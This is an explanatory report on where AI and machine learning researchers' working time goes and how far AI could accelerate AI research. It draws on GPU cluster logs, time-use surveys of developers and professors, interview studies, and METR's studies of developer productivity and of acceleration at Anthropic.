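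Faster individual work doesn't necessarily speed up the whole company's research by the same factor. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying this question at Anthropic between August and October 2026. Lorica reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that METR estimated the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. The estimated pace ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier one, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. At the low end, the pessimists' "modest effect" would still be a fair description. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

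All eight participants agreed that automation would centre on coding and debugging, not on creating hypotheses or analysing results. Coding and debugging did come first, but in a project that Anthropic published in April 2026, Claude agents proposed hypotheses, tested them and shared their findings with one another to study whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. The agents closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers, while two human researchers had closed about 23% in a week. People still chose the problem and decided how to score the answers, and the method didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

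In August and September 2025, a year after Owen's report, Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 people for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Fifteen of them drew the same distinction between having research ideas and carrying them out, and they often expected the ideas to be harder to automate. Two said the difficulty is telling good ideas from bad ones, since an AI system can easily produce many. The interviews were about automation and its risks and contain no account of a typical day, so they can't show whether planning takes more or less time than it did in 2024.

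Two participants in 2024 doubted whether researchers could hand over the implementation and still understand their experiments, and this practical objection has held up better than the forecasts. Anthropic quotes an employee who describes days when everything breaks, the reason is unclear, and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". Anthropic also expects human review to become the bottleneck if people can't read code as fast as Claude writes it. For researchers who use agents heavily, the long hours of coding and debugging in Owen's interviews therefore show how people worked before the change. Some of those hours may now go to reading code and working out what an agent has done.

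### From descriptions to measured hours

Several participants wanted tests that reflected what takes up researchers' time. P1 suggested "babysitting training runs" as a labour-intensive job worth testing. P5 noted that neither of the two tasks involved creating or selecting training data, which takes significant effort. P8 suggested tracking how researchers use their time and looking for the problems that take up most of it, because test designers might otherwise focus on the wrong tasks. Five participants would have preferred to measure how much more researchers get done with AI tools than to test whether an agent can finish a task alone.

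Owen called the study's time estimates "approximate and speculative" and suggested measuring time use through screen recordings or similar means as a natural next step. Repeating the measurements could also show how research work changes as AI takes over parts of it. Epoch AI has since produced a much more detailed list of research tasks, *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), but it rates how far AI automates each task, not how many hours people spend on it.

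## Waiting for experiments: what computer cluster records and researchers say

A job is a program that someone submits to a cluster, and that person may have to wait at several stages. If the run needs a lot of computing time, a colleague may have to approve it before it can enter the queue. The job then queues until enough processors are free, and then the run has to finish. If it fails, a person or an automated system has to restart it.

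The scheduler, the software that decides what runs next, logs when each job arrives, starts and ends. Queue times and run lengths are therefore well recorded, restarts less consistently, and approvals hardly at all. The logs also don't show what the person who submitted a job did while waiting for it.

### Queues

*Analysis of Large-Scale Multi-Tenant GPU Clusters for DNN Training Workloads* (Jeon, Venkataraman and colleagues, 2019) describes Philly, a Microsoft cluster on which hundreds of people trained models for products such as speech recognition. The log covers 96,260 jobs over 75 days in late 2017. Waits were mostly short. In one of the five largest groups of users, 10% of the jobs that needed a single graphics processor (GPU) waited ten minutes or more, compared with 25% of those that needed more than four. A job can't start until all its GPUs are free at once, and it runs faster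 if they are close together. For jobs on two or more GPUs, the search for a suitable set caused about 80% of the waiting time.

*Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) covers March to August 2023 in Acme, Shanghai AI Laboratory's data centre, where two clusters with a total of 4,704 GPUs were dedicated to language models. Evaluation jobs test a partly trained model so that developers can judge whether the training run is going well. They were the smallest jobs but waited longest, because the laboratory reserved most of the GPUs for pretraining and the evaluation jobs, which arrived in batches of around 60 tests, had to share the rest. In the newer cluster, they made up 92.9% of jobs but used only 0.8% of GPU time.

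*Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2024) analyses 4 million jobs over 11 months on two research clusters at Meta. It gives no typical queueing time, but it describes how urgent jobs, which tend to be large, can push out less urgent ones that have run for at least two hours. On the bigger cluster, 10% of jobs ended this way. A long run may therefore consist of several jobs, each with its own wait in the queue.

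A more recent record shows much longer queues. Sheinberg, Gupta and Li (2026), in *Plenty of Room in the Middle*, logged 7,399 jobs by 150 people over ten days at Princeton University in autumn 2024. The median wait was nearly two hours for one GPU and two days for several. Few of these people were machine learning researchers. Chemistry and chemical engineering accounted for two-thirds of the jobs, and computer science for 4%.

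Part of the Princeton queue was avoidable. Each job reserved whole GPUs, and on average the cluster used only 29% of its GPU computing capacity. People also had to say how long their job would take, and only about a fifth came within a factor of two. Asking for too much time lengthens the wait, because the scheduler has to find a longer slot. The queues may also have changed the experiments. Sheinberg and colleagues suggest that long waits for several GPUs are one reason 95% of jobs asked for just one.

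### How long runs last

The typical length of a run depends heavily on what counts as a run. Philly automatically retried failed jobs and recorded all attempts as one job. *Characterization and Prediction of Deep Learning Workloads in Large-Scale GPU Datacenters* (2021) compares Philly with newer clusters at the Chinese company SenseTime. It finds that Philly's average falls to 4.8 hours if each attempt is counted separately.

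The median GPU job at Acme lasted two minutes. Many jobs were small tests, and about 40% of all jobs failed, often right at the start, so the median doesn't show how long researchers usually waited for a useful result. Pretraining made up 3.2% of the jobs in the newer cluster but took 94% of its GPU time.

*SAKURAONE* (Konishi, Tsubouchi and Tsuruta, 2026) describes a cluster dedicated to a single project. Between December 2024 and March 2025, a team used its 800 GPUs to adapt two existing language models to Japanese medicine. Most jobs finished within tens of minutes, but 13.6% of those on 17 to 32 servers ran for more than a week.

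Jobs that people cancelled took 73.5% of the GPU time. Konishi and colleagues explain that it is hard to know beforehand how much training a model needs, so people set a generous maximum, watch the progress charts and stop the run when the model no longer improves. People were therefore doing some work during these week-long runs, but the log doesn't record whether this took them five minutes or two hours a day.

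| Cluster | Period | Jobs | Wait in the queue | Length of run | Jobs that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philly (Microsoft) | Oct–Dec 2017 | 96,260 | Mostly under 10 minutes in one large group | Average 4.8 hours per attempt | 17.2%, after retries |
| Acme (Shanghai) | Mar–Aug 2023 | 684,000 on GPUs | Longest for evaluation jobs | Median 2 minutes | About 40% |
| Meta's larger research cluster | 11 months, 2023–24 | 4 million, including the smaller cluster | Not given | At most 7 days per job | 24% |
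| Princeton | 10 days, autumn 2024 | 7,399 | Median nearly 2 hours for one GPU, 2 days for several | About half under 2 hours | 3.2%, and another 34.2% hit their time limit |
| SAKURAONE (Japan) | Dec 2024–Mar 2025 | Not given | Not given | Mostly within tens of minutes | 16.9% |

The logs rarely show what a job was for. *OmniPilot* (2026) searched a scheduler's history of 500,000 jobs for those that used vLLM, a popular program for running trained language models, and could identify only 903. A log like that doesn't distinguish a researcher's main experiment from a quick test or a forgotten session.

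### Failures and restarts

The failure rates in the table are not directly comparable. In the Philly data, a job counts as unsuccessful only if its retries also failed. At Princeton, users deliberately let some jobs hit their time limit, because the jobs had saved their progress and could continue later.

Most failures used little computing time. On Philly, half of the syntax errors stopped a job within 35 seconds, and the 16.9% of SAKURAONE jobs that failed used 0.3% of the GPU time. They may still have taken people a lot of time, since somebody had to find and correct each mistake. Philly users also tended to run into the same problem repeatedly. For the eight most common causes, an affected user averaged 38.8 failures from the same cause in 75 days, including automatic retries.

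Hardware faults are rarer but disrupt large runs most, because one broken part can stop all the processors. Kokolis and colleagues report that a job on 1,024 GPUs runs for an average of 7.9 hours before failing, though the failure rate they calculate for the larger cluster implies about 29 hours. From that rate, they project 1.8 hours for a job on 16,384 GPUs. Meta trained Llama 3 on that many GPUs, and its run was interrupted somewhat less often than the projection. According to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026), the run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours, and still spent over 90% of its time on effective training.

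Kokolis and colleagues also show how failures lengthen a run. They divide its elapsed time into queueing, productive computing and unproductive computing. If the queue is short, the productive share is roughly

$$\frac{1 - f\,(u + c/2)}{1 + s/c},$$

where $f$ is the number of failures per minute, $u$ the minutes needed to restart, $c$ the minutes between saved copies of the model and $s$ the minutes needed to save one. Each failure costs the restart plus, on average, half the work since the last copy. The denominator accounts for the time spent saving.

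At the larger cluster's rate of 6.5 failures per 1,000 server-days, a run on 2,048 GPUs (256 servers) fails about 1.7 times a day. If saving and restarting take five minutes each, the best interval between saves is about 93 minutes, and the productive share is 0.89. A run that needs seven days of productive computing then takes about 20 hours longer, or a little more if it has to queue. Kokolis and colleagues estimate a share of about 0.9 for real runs of 2,048 to 4,096 GPUs, but they also assumed the five-minute times.

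A failure takes up less staff time when more of the recovery is automatic. In early 2023, developers at Shanghai AI Laboratory restarted large runs by hand and took turns being on call, including at night. After a fault in the links between GPUs, the median job restarted within 12 seconds, but the average wait was 96 minutes because a few jobs took very long. The laboratory then built a system that diagnoses faults and restarts runs. By the laboratory's own rough estimate, the system cut manual work by about 90%.

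*Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar system at the company behind TikTok. Over three months, 778,135 training jobs had about 55,000 incidents. When a fault produced a clear error message, detecting it took around a minute and finding its source took another two to 15 minutes. Runs that stopped making progress were harder to diagnose, and one took staff more than an hour and a half. Finding the machines behind a fault that silently corrupted calculations took over eight hours of testing. So even with automatic recovery, people have to deal with some of the most time-consuming faults.

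In 9,582 of the ByteDance incidents, people stopped the run to change the code or data, though nothing had broken. Faults and deliberate changes together split one job on about 1,000 GPUs into 28 runs over ten days. Measuring only the time until training resumed would count all of these interruptions as waiting, even though some were part of the research.

At SAKURAONE, restarting a server fixed 10 of 21 hardware and network faults, while three needed replacement parts that took days or weeks to arrive. Konishi and colleagues say that most faults lasted only minutes. They did not calculate an average repair time because their records came from chat messages with imprecise times.

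### Permission to use the cluster

Microsoft gave each group of Philly users a quota of GPUs, and Meta sets a quota for each project. Researchers can simply submit jobs that fit within the quota, but a larger run may need a manager's approval or a deal with another team.

These decisions take place before the job reaches the scheduler. If a manager takes two days to approve a run that then queues for an hour, the log records a wait of one hour. The closest measure in the cluster records is Philly's count of delays caused by a group using up its quota. These made up 37% of delays in one group that often exceeded its share. But they were still waits for a machine, and they ended automatically when GPUs became free. None of these records measure how long researchers wait for a person's decision.

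### How many runs an experiment needs

Ines, the research engineer in the earlier example, needed two runs for her comparison. Published experiments usually take far more. Bouthillier and Varoquaux (2020), in *Survey of machine-learning experimental methods at NeurIPS2019 and ICLR2020*, asked researchers with papers at these two leading conferences how they had run their experiments. The response rates were 35.6% and 48.6%. The vast majority of those with experiments had tuned their method's settings, such as how quickly the model learns. They typically tuned three to five settings, using fewer than 50 training runs. They compared their method with about four existing methods, or baselines, and most tuned those too. For each model and task, they typically reported four results to show how much the scores varied.

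Suppose a researcher tunes a new method and four baselines with 40 runs each, then runs each of the five methods four more times for the final results. That makes 220 runs for a single task. The survey doesn't include how many runs authors used for baselines, so the true number may be much lower. But the count also leaves out any runs that didn't make it into the paper.

If each run takes an hour on one GPU, the 220 runs take more than nine days one after another. With 20 GPUs they take 11 hours, most of which can be overnight. But the runs can be done in parallel only if the researcher can choose the settings in advance. Almost half of the authors who tuned their settings did so by hand, which usually means looking at one result before choosing what to try next.

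Bouthillier and Varoquaux think authors made so few runs because training is expensive. A shortage of computing power can therefore leave researchers with weaker evidence instead of longer waits, and this effect wouldn't show up in a survey of their working hours.

### Why machine hours are not waiting hours

Cluster records, like elapsed time in general, are a poor guide to researchers' active time. One person's jobs wait side by side, often overnight, while the person does something else, so treating machine time as personal waiting time gives absurd totals. The jobs in Meta's two clusters used over 150 million GPU-hours in 11 months, which would fill the working time of nearly 80,000 people if each were an hour of somebody's waiting. At Princeton, the average user submitted about five jobs a day, so if each job queued for two hours, the waits would add up to ten hours a day per user.

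Two of Ines's colleagues, Jonas and Mei, show how large the difference can be. Each of their training runs lasts seven hours and ten minutes and needs an hour of active work: 20 minutes to prepare, ten minutes for a check along the way and 30 minutes to read the results.

Jonas has one run, and everything else he could do depends on its result. In an eight-hour day he works for one hour and waits for seven. Mei has six runs on separate questions, staggered so that she doesn't have to attend to them all at once. She spends six hours a day actively working on them. She also returns to each run three times and needs about five minutes each time to remember what she was testing and why, which adds 90 minutes. She waits for only half an hour, but she spends a fifth of her working time switching between runs.

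In general, if a day has $T$ minutes and each of $n$ runs needs $a$ minutes of work and $s$ minutes of switching, the time left for waiting is

$$T - n(a + s).$$

For Mei this is $480 - 6 \times (60 + 15) = 30$ minutes. A seventh run would make it $-45$ minutes, so she would work late or leave some results unread until the next day. A faster cluster would then no longer help her much, though it would help Jonas a great deal.

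The figures are invented, and the five minutes for switching may be too low for difficult work. Mei gets six results a day only because her questions don't depend on one another. If the second experiment depends on the result of the first, as it often does, she can't start it any earlier, even with more GPUs. She also needs six times as much computing power as Jonas, which her group's quota may not allow.

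### Computing power as a limit on research

In Forethought's 2024 interviews, Leibowich, Jurkovic and Davidson asked the five researchers to imagine that each employee of an AI company gets 30 digital copies that think 30 times as fast as a person. The company would then have 900 times as much thinking, but its computing power for experiments would grow only as fast as it had in recent years. Forethought summarises the answers as progress two to 20 times as fast, although one researcher expected three years of progress to take two years, which is only 1.5 times as fast.

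Most of the five named the running time of experiments as the main obstacle. One said that limited computing power was already holding research back, because there was a backlog of experiments to run. People at these companies can still work while experiments wait. Someone with more ideas than GPUs can spend the day deciding which ideas to test, and would report that time as planning.

The researchers also estimated how far the company could get around the limit:

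| Researcher | Overall progress | Better-designed experiments | Smaller experiments where possible | Better sharing of GPUs and staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 years' worth in 4–5 | 15% faster | 5% faster | 20% faster |
| 2 | 5 years' worth in 1.5 | Less than from fixing all bugs | More than from fixing all bugs | About the same as from fixing all bugs |
| 3 | 60 years' worth in 3 | 2–4 times as fast | 10 times | 10–100 times |
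| 4 | 10 years' worth in 3–4 | 2–5 times as fast | "massively speeds things up" | "Doesn't matter very much" |
| 5 | 10 years' worth in 1–2 | 10–15% faster | 15–20% faster | 5% faster |

Researcher 2 estimated the gain from fixing all bugs at 1.5 to two times. The estimates for design and size apply only to the experimental part of a project, while those for sharing apply to the whole project. An average would be meaningless because there were only five people and their answers ranged from 5% to a hundredfold.

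The argument for smaller experiments is that they need little computing power, so a company could test many more ideas if AI took over the coding. One interviewee objected that some methods fail in small models and work in large ones. Training on human feedback, for example, may do nothing for GPT-1 or GPT-2 even though it works for GPT-3 and GPT-4. Researchers could choose the smallest model that still gives a reliable answer, and one researcher expected AI systems to develop better intuitions than people have about which size to choose. But somebody would still have to do enough large runs to find out which small results can be trusted. Small experiments are likely to save more computing power when researchers test familiar kinds of change than when they test new ones.

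Researchers were similarly split over how much choosing better experiments would help. The sceptics thought that competent researchers already choose well and that random variation in results limits how much better anyone could do. But one researcher suspected that a few experiments provide most of the value, so a company that picked more of those would gain a lot.

The cluster records also offer some evidence on whether researchers could stop runs sooner. For about 2,500 Philly jobs, Jeon and colleagues could see how the training error fell over time. Around three-quarters of the successful jobs came within 0.1% of their lowest error in the first 40% of training. This suggests large savings in training time, unless the researcher wants to measure the last 0.1%. But the data are from 2017, and the SAKURAONE team was already watching its runs and stopping them early, so some of the gain that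 the optimists expected from AI may already have been made.

One interviewee thought better GPU sharing would gain little because companies already use their GPUs very efficiently, especially in large experiments. SAKURAONE fits that description. Its median job on 17 to 32 servers kept the GPUs 98.4% busy, compared with around 20% for jobs on one or two servers. Jobs on a single server took only 1.8% of all GPU time, so using those GPUs perfectly would free very little capacity for large runs, though it could shorten the queue for small ones. The researcher who expected large gains was thinking of companies whose teams pursue questionable projects and whose executives are slow to pass on information.

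## Meetings, reading and writing: evidence from software developers and other scientists

There seems to be no good measurement of how many hours machine learning researchers spend in meetings, reading papers or writing them. The available sources are a ranking, some advice and a few records of single projects.

In a survey in *GhostCite* (2026), a study of invalid references in scientific papers, researchers in AI, machine learning and computer security named up to two stages of writing a paper that took them the most time. Of the 175 answers, 62 were for working out the ideas, 36 for writing the introduction and only five for formatting references. Like CrowdFlower's chart of what data scientists do most, this gives a ranking but no hours. A supervisor at Aalto University in Finland tells PhD students in machine learning to read for at least 20% of their working time, but this doesn't show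 how much they actually read.

Logs of AI use don't show how long people spend reading either. *From Experiments to Decisions* (2026) uses logs to estimate the hours of human effort that went into a project in which coding agents took part in a competition. The logs contain 483 instructions to the agents but no record of anyone reading the replies, so the estimate assumes a reading speed and how much of each reply the person read. Some replies are also missing. The middle estimate of the total is 20 hours if reading each missing reply took no time, and 36 hours if it took five minutes.

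This section therefore uses evidence from two other groups. Software developers, like machine learning researchers at companies, write code, check their colleagues' code and go to project meetings. University scientists read and write papers, review other people's papers and supervise students. Each group does part of a machine learning researcher's job, along with work that many such researchers never do.

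### What developers did in the past five days

*Time Warp*, the Microsoft survey, is the most detailed recent study of a developer's week. The researchers interviewed 12 developers and drew up a list of 16 activities. In June and July 2024 they sent a survey to 6,000 randomly chosen developers in India and the US, none of them managers, and 484 (8%) completed it. Respondents entered the hours they had spent on each activity over the last five working days, and the researchers converted these to shares of each person's total. Respondents also said what percentage of an ideal week each activity would take.

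| Activity | Actual week | Ideal week |
|---|---|---|
| Communication and meetings | 12% | Less |
| Coding new features | 11% | 20% |
| Debugging during development | 9% | Less |
| Designing new systems | 6% | 15% |
| Code review | 5% | More |

These five activities took the most time, but they add up to only 43%. Even if each of the other 11 activities had also taken 5%, the total would be 98%, and some of them took very little. The figures are probably medians, since they accompany a chart that marks medians, so, like Munson's, they need not add up to 100%.

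The 11% for coding covers only time spent "coding new features". Suppose a developer spends seven hours adding a search box to a website: two hours writing it, one writing tests, two finding out why it returns nothing, one tidying the code, half an hour repairing a broken installation and half an hour answering a reviewer. Only the first two hours would count as "coding new features" on the Microsoft list, and the other five would fall under five other categories. On a shorter list, all seven hours might count as programming.

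Coding, debugging, design and code review add up to 31% of the week. The true share of engineering is probably higher, because the paper lists tests, refactoring, development environment setup and monitoring separately and gives no percentages for them. About a third is therefore a better starting estimate of how much of the week a coding agent could affect than the 11% spent on coding alone.

Studies that divide work into fewer activities give larger figures for coding. *Satisfaction and Performance of Software Developers during Enforced Work from Home* (2021) reproduces the results of an earlier study by Meyer and colleagues, in which coding took 17% of a typical workday and fixing bugs 14%. Adding testing, code review and specification brings the total to 47%. In *Understanding coordination in global software engineering* (2020), developers at one global company reported 5.4 hours of programming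 a day, 1.6 hours of testing and about two hours of meetings. Programming is 60% of those nine hours, but some of the answers may be too high, since nine hours leave little time for email or lunch. A Microsoft article on productivity in the age of AI agents puts new code at roughly 15% of a developer's day and all hands-on coding, including testing and debugging, at 25–30%.

Different categories can't account for all the differences. In Meyer and colleagues' study, meetings took 15% of the day and email another 10%, whereas the single category covering both in the Microsoft survey took 12%. Some of the remaining time may be in Microsoft's separate categories for managing tasks and mentoring. The Microsoft survey also took place during a company-wide push on security, which probably took time away from other work. The researchers tried to reduce this effect by sending invitations over a month.

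Meeting hours also depend on a person's role. Developers and testers at the global company spent two hours a day in meetings, about twice as much as 12% of a 40-hour week. The company's managers reported spending about 27 hours a week in scheduled meetings and unscheduled conversations, split almost evenly between the two. Developers working from home during the pandemic spent only 8–10% of the day in meetings.

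The Microsoft developers wanted fewer meetings, but it is less clear that meetings made them unproductive. Spending ten percentage points more of the week on communication than a developer wanted was associated with self-rated productivity only 0.08 lower on a five-level scale. Meetings may not have caused even this small difference, because a project in trouble can lead to both extra meetings and a bad week.

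Learning new technologies, the category closest to a researcher's reading, was among the activities developers spent the least time on, and they wanted to do more of it. When asked which tasks they would like to automate, they most often named documentation (82 of 242 answers). Many of these answers were complaints from people who read documentation. One developer described losing a lot of time trying to understand how parts of the code depend on each other, which better documentation would have explained.

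### What professors do all week

Myers, Tham and colleagues surveyed professors at about 150 of the most research-intensive US universities between October 2022 and March 2023 (*New Facts and Data about Professors and their Research*, 2023). Only 4,357 of the 130,785 people they emailed (3.3%) completed the survey, but the respondents had published about as much and won about as many grants as those invited. The professors expected to work 49 hours a week, with 37% of their time going to research, 27% to teaching, 16% to administration, 9% to raising funds and 11% to clinical work and everything else.

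Myers and colleagues asked for people's best guess about how they would spend their time over the next five years, so that an unusual academic term wouldn't distort the answers, but professors may be too hopeful about, for example, getting off a committee. Only 76 of the respondents were computer scientists, and the survey counts reading, writing papers and running experiments together as research. *Some Tradeoffs of Competition in Grant Contests* (2022) uses answers to a similar five-year question and reports a similar share for research but a much higher share for fundraising, at 15%.

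Two other studies asked people about time they had already worked. In autumn 2018, faculty at Iowa State University tracked their hours in different weeks of the term, according to Inside Iowa State's *Report shows how a faculty work week is spent* (2019). Ziker's *The Long, Lonely Job of Homo Academicus* describes a study at Boise State University in which 30 volunteers told student interviewers everything they had done the day before. The interviews covered 166 days.

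| Study | Who took part | Hours a week | Research | Teaching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myers and colleagues | 4,357 US professors | 49 | 37%, including supervision | 27% |
| *Some Tradeoffs of Competition in Grant Contests* | Professors | 51 | 38% | Not separate |
| Inside Iowa State | Tenured and tenure-track faculty | 54.8 | 39% | 40%, including mentoring of student research |
| Ziker | 30 volunteers | 61 | About 19% | About 40% |

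The figures for teaching depend on how supervision is classified. Myers and colleagues' survey counts time spent helping students with their experiments as research, while Iowa State counts it as teaching. For a professor who spends five hours of a 49-hour week this way, the choice moves about ten percentage points between the two categories. It would affect machine learning professors with many PhD students more than most.

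Of the four studies, only Ziker's has separate figures for reading and writing. For its volunteers, the percentages work out to about an hour and a half a week reading the literature, the same writing manuscripts and about 40 minutes on peer review, compared with nearly nine hours in meetings and seven and a half on email.

Ziker's team recorded both what people were doing and what it was for, so an email to a co-author about an experiment counts as email in one set of figures and as research in the other. "Primary research" took only 3% of weekday work, but all work done for the sake of research took 17% on weekdays and 27% at weekends.

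The figures for reading and writing are probably too low for most researchers. Boise State's standard workload was 60% teaching, the interviews took place in term time, and Ziker does most research and writing during the breaks. Still, 90 minutes of reading a week is far below the Aalto supervisor's 20%, which would be eight hours of a 40-hour week. By contrast, Grimwade's *A Week in a Scientist's Life* reports an older survey in which 347 readers of *The Scientist* magazine worked an average of 52 hours a week and spent more than half of that time on experiments, writing and reading combined. It gives no separate figures for the three activities.

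### Applying for money

Each grant application takes scientists weeks. Lead applicants in astronomy and psychology spent an average of 116 hours on a proposal and their co-applicants 55, according to *To Apply or Not to Apply* (2015). The hours they reported were unrelated to whether the proposal won funding. In *If You Can't Measure It, You Can't Manage It*, the head of a laboratory reports tracking several proposals, which took 80–100 hours each. Revising a rejected proposal saved almost no time, though the laboratory head had thought it did before measuring it.

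The surveys of professors are roughly consistent with this. If professors spend 9% of a 49-hour week on fundraising for 48 weeks a year, they spend about 210 hours on it, enough for nearly two proposals at 116 hours each. The 15% in the other survey would be enough for about three.

Some of the time spent on grant applications overlaps with research. *The costs and benefits of research grant funding peer review* breaks down how applicants spent their time on an application. Arguing the case took 30%, designing the research 14%, and background reading and preliminary analysis another 14%. So more than a quarter of grant writing is work that Owen's interviewees would have called planning or studying other people's work. If the proposal is funded, the scientist may have less planning to do later.

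In early 2012, the Federal Demonstration Partnership, which brings together US research institutions and federal agencies, surveyed more than 13,000 leaders of federally funded projects. Kuali's *Researchers Just Want to Do Research!* (2020) gives the frequently repeated figure that they spent 42% of "their time" on research administration. The summary by Kuali, which sells software for such administration, doesn't make clear whether this is a share of the whole week or only of the time spent on research. The second is more plausible, because 42% of a 49-hour week would be over 20 hours, while Myers and colleagues' professors expected to spend about 12 hours on administration and fundraising combined.

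### In a university machine learning group

Most people in a machine learning group are students and postdocs, so the averages for professors don't represent them well. In physics, graduate students and postdocs spend roughly 70–90% of their time on research and established professors roughly 30–60%, according to *The Link Between Large Scientific Collaboration and Productivity* (2024). The 40 full-time PhD students in *Advancing science or advancing careers?* worked 46 hours a week on average.

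In a group with one professor and six PhD students who each spend 80% of a 46-hour week on research, the students do about 220 hours of research a week. If the professor fits Myers and colleagues' average, the professor adds 18, or about 8% of the group's total. A tool that halved the time spent on grant applications would help the professor but hardly change the group's research hours. A tool that made the students' experiments faster would matter far more.

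Supervision also takes up a larger share of the professor's week than of each student's. If the professor meets each of six students for an hour a week, the meetings take up 12% of the professor's 49-hour week but only 2% of each student's. Meetings may be less frequent in other fields. The head of a computational biology group, in *How to Grow a Computational Biology Lab*, saw individual members every two to six weeks, and more often when they were preparing a paper together. The group head had also recorded each day's activities to find out why the workload had become unmanageable, and found that email was the main cause.

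The change from student to supervisor can happen quickly. Two postdocs tracked their time for *Days in the Life of a Senior Postdoc*. One spent most of their time on laboratory work and data analysis at first, and later on meetings, administration and writing, including grant applications. Owen's interviewees described a similar shift in AI research.

Time spent on peer review is harder to estimate from the faculty studies, because machine learning researchers publish mainly at conferences, while most of the professors surveyed work in fields that rely on journals or books. Empirical software engineering is a closer match. *The State of Peer Review in Empirical Software Engineering* (2026) estimates that researchers in that field write 25 to 32 reviews a year, about two-thirds of them for conferences. The survey doesn't include the time per review. If each review takes four hours, which is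 a guess, reviewing would take 100 to 128 hours a year, or between two and three hours a week. That is three or four times as much as Ziker's volunteers spent.

The field's informal rule is to review three papers for every paper submitted, with PhD students exempt. If a machine learning group followed the same rule and submitted eight papers a year, its professor and postdocs would have 24 reviews to share. Each paper the students submitted would add to that total, so a tool that speeds up experiments and writing could give the professor and postdocs more papers to read and review.

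Conference deadlines also determine when researchers do this work. A PhD student who submits two papers a year and spends 60 hours writing each one, all in the three weeks before the deadline, would spend about 5% of the year's working time on writing but 43% during those weeks. A survey about the past five working days could find that the student hardly writes or does little else, depending on the week. Reviewing is also concentrated in short periods, because a conference sends out all its submissions at once. Iowa State spread its tracking across the term for a similar reason, and a study of machine learning researchers would need to cover a whole year.

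### In a company lab

Researchers at companies don't teach undergraduates and rarely apply for grants, so the largest figures in the faculty studies, apart from research itself, are mostly irrelevant to them. But not all of those hours should be counted as research instead, because company researchers still do some similar work. Asking a manager for more computing power, for example, resembles a much shorter grant application.

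The developer studies are a better guide to meetings, and they are the closest evidence there is apart from Anthropic's data on its own staff. They suggest that a researcher without management duties might spend between an eighth of the week (from Microsoft) and a quarter (from Meyer and colleagues' combined total for meetings and email) in meetings and related communication. Someone who leads a team may spend closer to the managers' 27 hours a week.

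The time spent reading and writing is the most uncertain. Company researchers who publish face the same conference deadlines and may review papers too. Others mostly write for colleagues, as Ines did with her two-page note. Such a note needs no literature review and doesn't have to win over anonymous reviewers, so it probably takes much less time than a paper. But this also means a large lab can produce more notes than anyone has time to read. The Microsoft developers' complaints about documentation suggest that when a team skips the writing, its colleagues may spend longer working out what it did.

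Code review may take the place of some peer review. It took 5% of the Microsoft developers' week in 2024, or two hours of a 40-hour week, which is close to the estimate for reviewing papers in software engineering. However, code review comes in small pieces throughout the year, and it can hold up a project in a way that reviewing a stranger's conference paper would not, because a colleague may be unable to continue until the review is done.

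## Recording work directly: screen recordings, time logs and a proposal for AI companies

In the surveys, developers and professors mostly reported their hours from memory. METR instead had programmers record their screens as they worked, to find out whether AI made them faster. It also labelled what each person was doing in part of the footage, in intervals of about ten seconds.

### Screen recordings of 74 programming tasks

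*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* describes a trial in which 16 developers completed 246 tasks on large open-source projects that they had worked on for an average of five years. The developers listed real bug reports and feature requests, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. METR then chose at random whether AI was allowed on each task. Developers could use any AI tools on 136 tasks and none on the other 110. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

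METR labelled 128 recordings by hand, totalling 143 hours, or 29% of the time the developers spent on the trial. It then dropped recordings that showed someone breaking the rules on AI, had more than a tenth of the footage missing or broken, or differed in length by more than 20% from the time the developer had reported. This left 74 tasks and 84 hours.

The 27 detailed labels fell into eight groups: writing code, testing and debugging, reading or searching for information, managing code versions and the computer's set-up, prompting an AI system, waiting for its output, reviewing that output, and being idle or doing something else.

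When developers could use AI, they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information. Instead they wrote prompts, waited for AI output (4% of their time), and reviewed and cleaned up that output (9%). They also spent somewhat more of their time idle, and the recordings don't show why. Developers didn't use AI in about one in six of the labelled tasks that allowed it.

These are shares of the time spent on a programming task, so they can't be compared with the 11% of the working week that Microsoft's developers spent on new features. The trial left out the time developers spend reviewing other people's code and discussing designs. METR also asked developers to split up anything longer than two hours, and the 74 tasks lasted 68 minutes on average, compared with two hours for all 246.

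Tasks took 19% longer when developers were allowed to use AI. The developers had forecast that AI would cut the time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut the time by 20%. For example, if a task took 119 minutes with AI, it would have taken 149 minutes without AI by the developers' estimate, but 100 by METR's comparison.

Poor memory for hours does not easily explain this gap, because METR calculated the slowdown from times that the developers themselves reported after each task. Errors in those reports would distort the comparison only if they differed between tasks with and without AI. The developers misjudged how long the same task would have taken under the other condition, which they never saw. Polls that ask staff how much AI speeds them up depend on the same judgement. In May 2026 METR published such a survey of 349 technical workers, whose median answers put the value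 of their work at 1.4 to 2 times what it would be without AI. METR warned that there were reasons to doubt the size of the effect.

The recorded shares roughly show where the extra time went. In a task of 119 minutes, waiting (4%) and reviewing (9%) take about 15 minutes. The rest takes 104 minutes, slightly more than the whole task would have taken without AI. So if the shares and the slowdown hold for the same tasks, prompting, idle time and perhaps testing used up all the time that AI saved on coding and reading.

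METR measured the slowdown in early 2025, among developers who knew their code extremely well. Its likely explanations include that familiarity, unreliable AI, and the size of the projects, which averaged over a million lines of code. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions, and one spent at least an hour on a failed attempt with AI before doing the task by hand. A researcher who writes a short new program to test an idea is in a very different position, and METR said at the time that its results were compatible with large speed-ups on small new projects.

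### Developers who wouldn't work without AI

METR started a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. Together, the developers contributed over 800 tasks from 143 projects.

| Trial | Developers | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| February–June 2025 | 16 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
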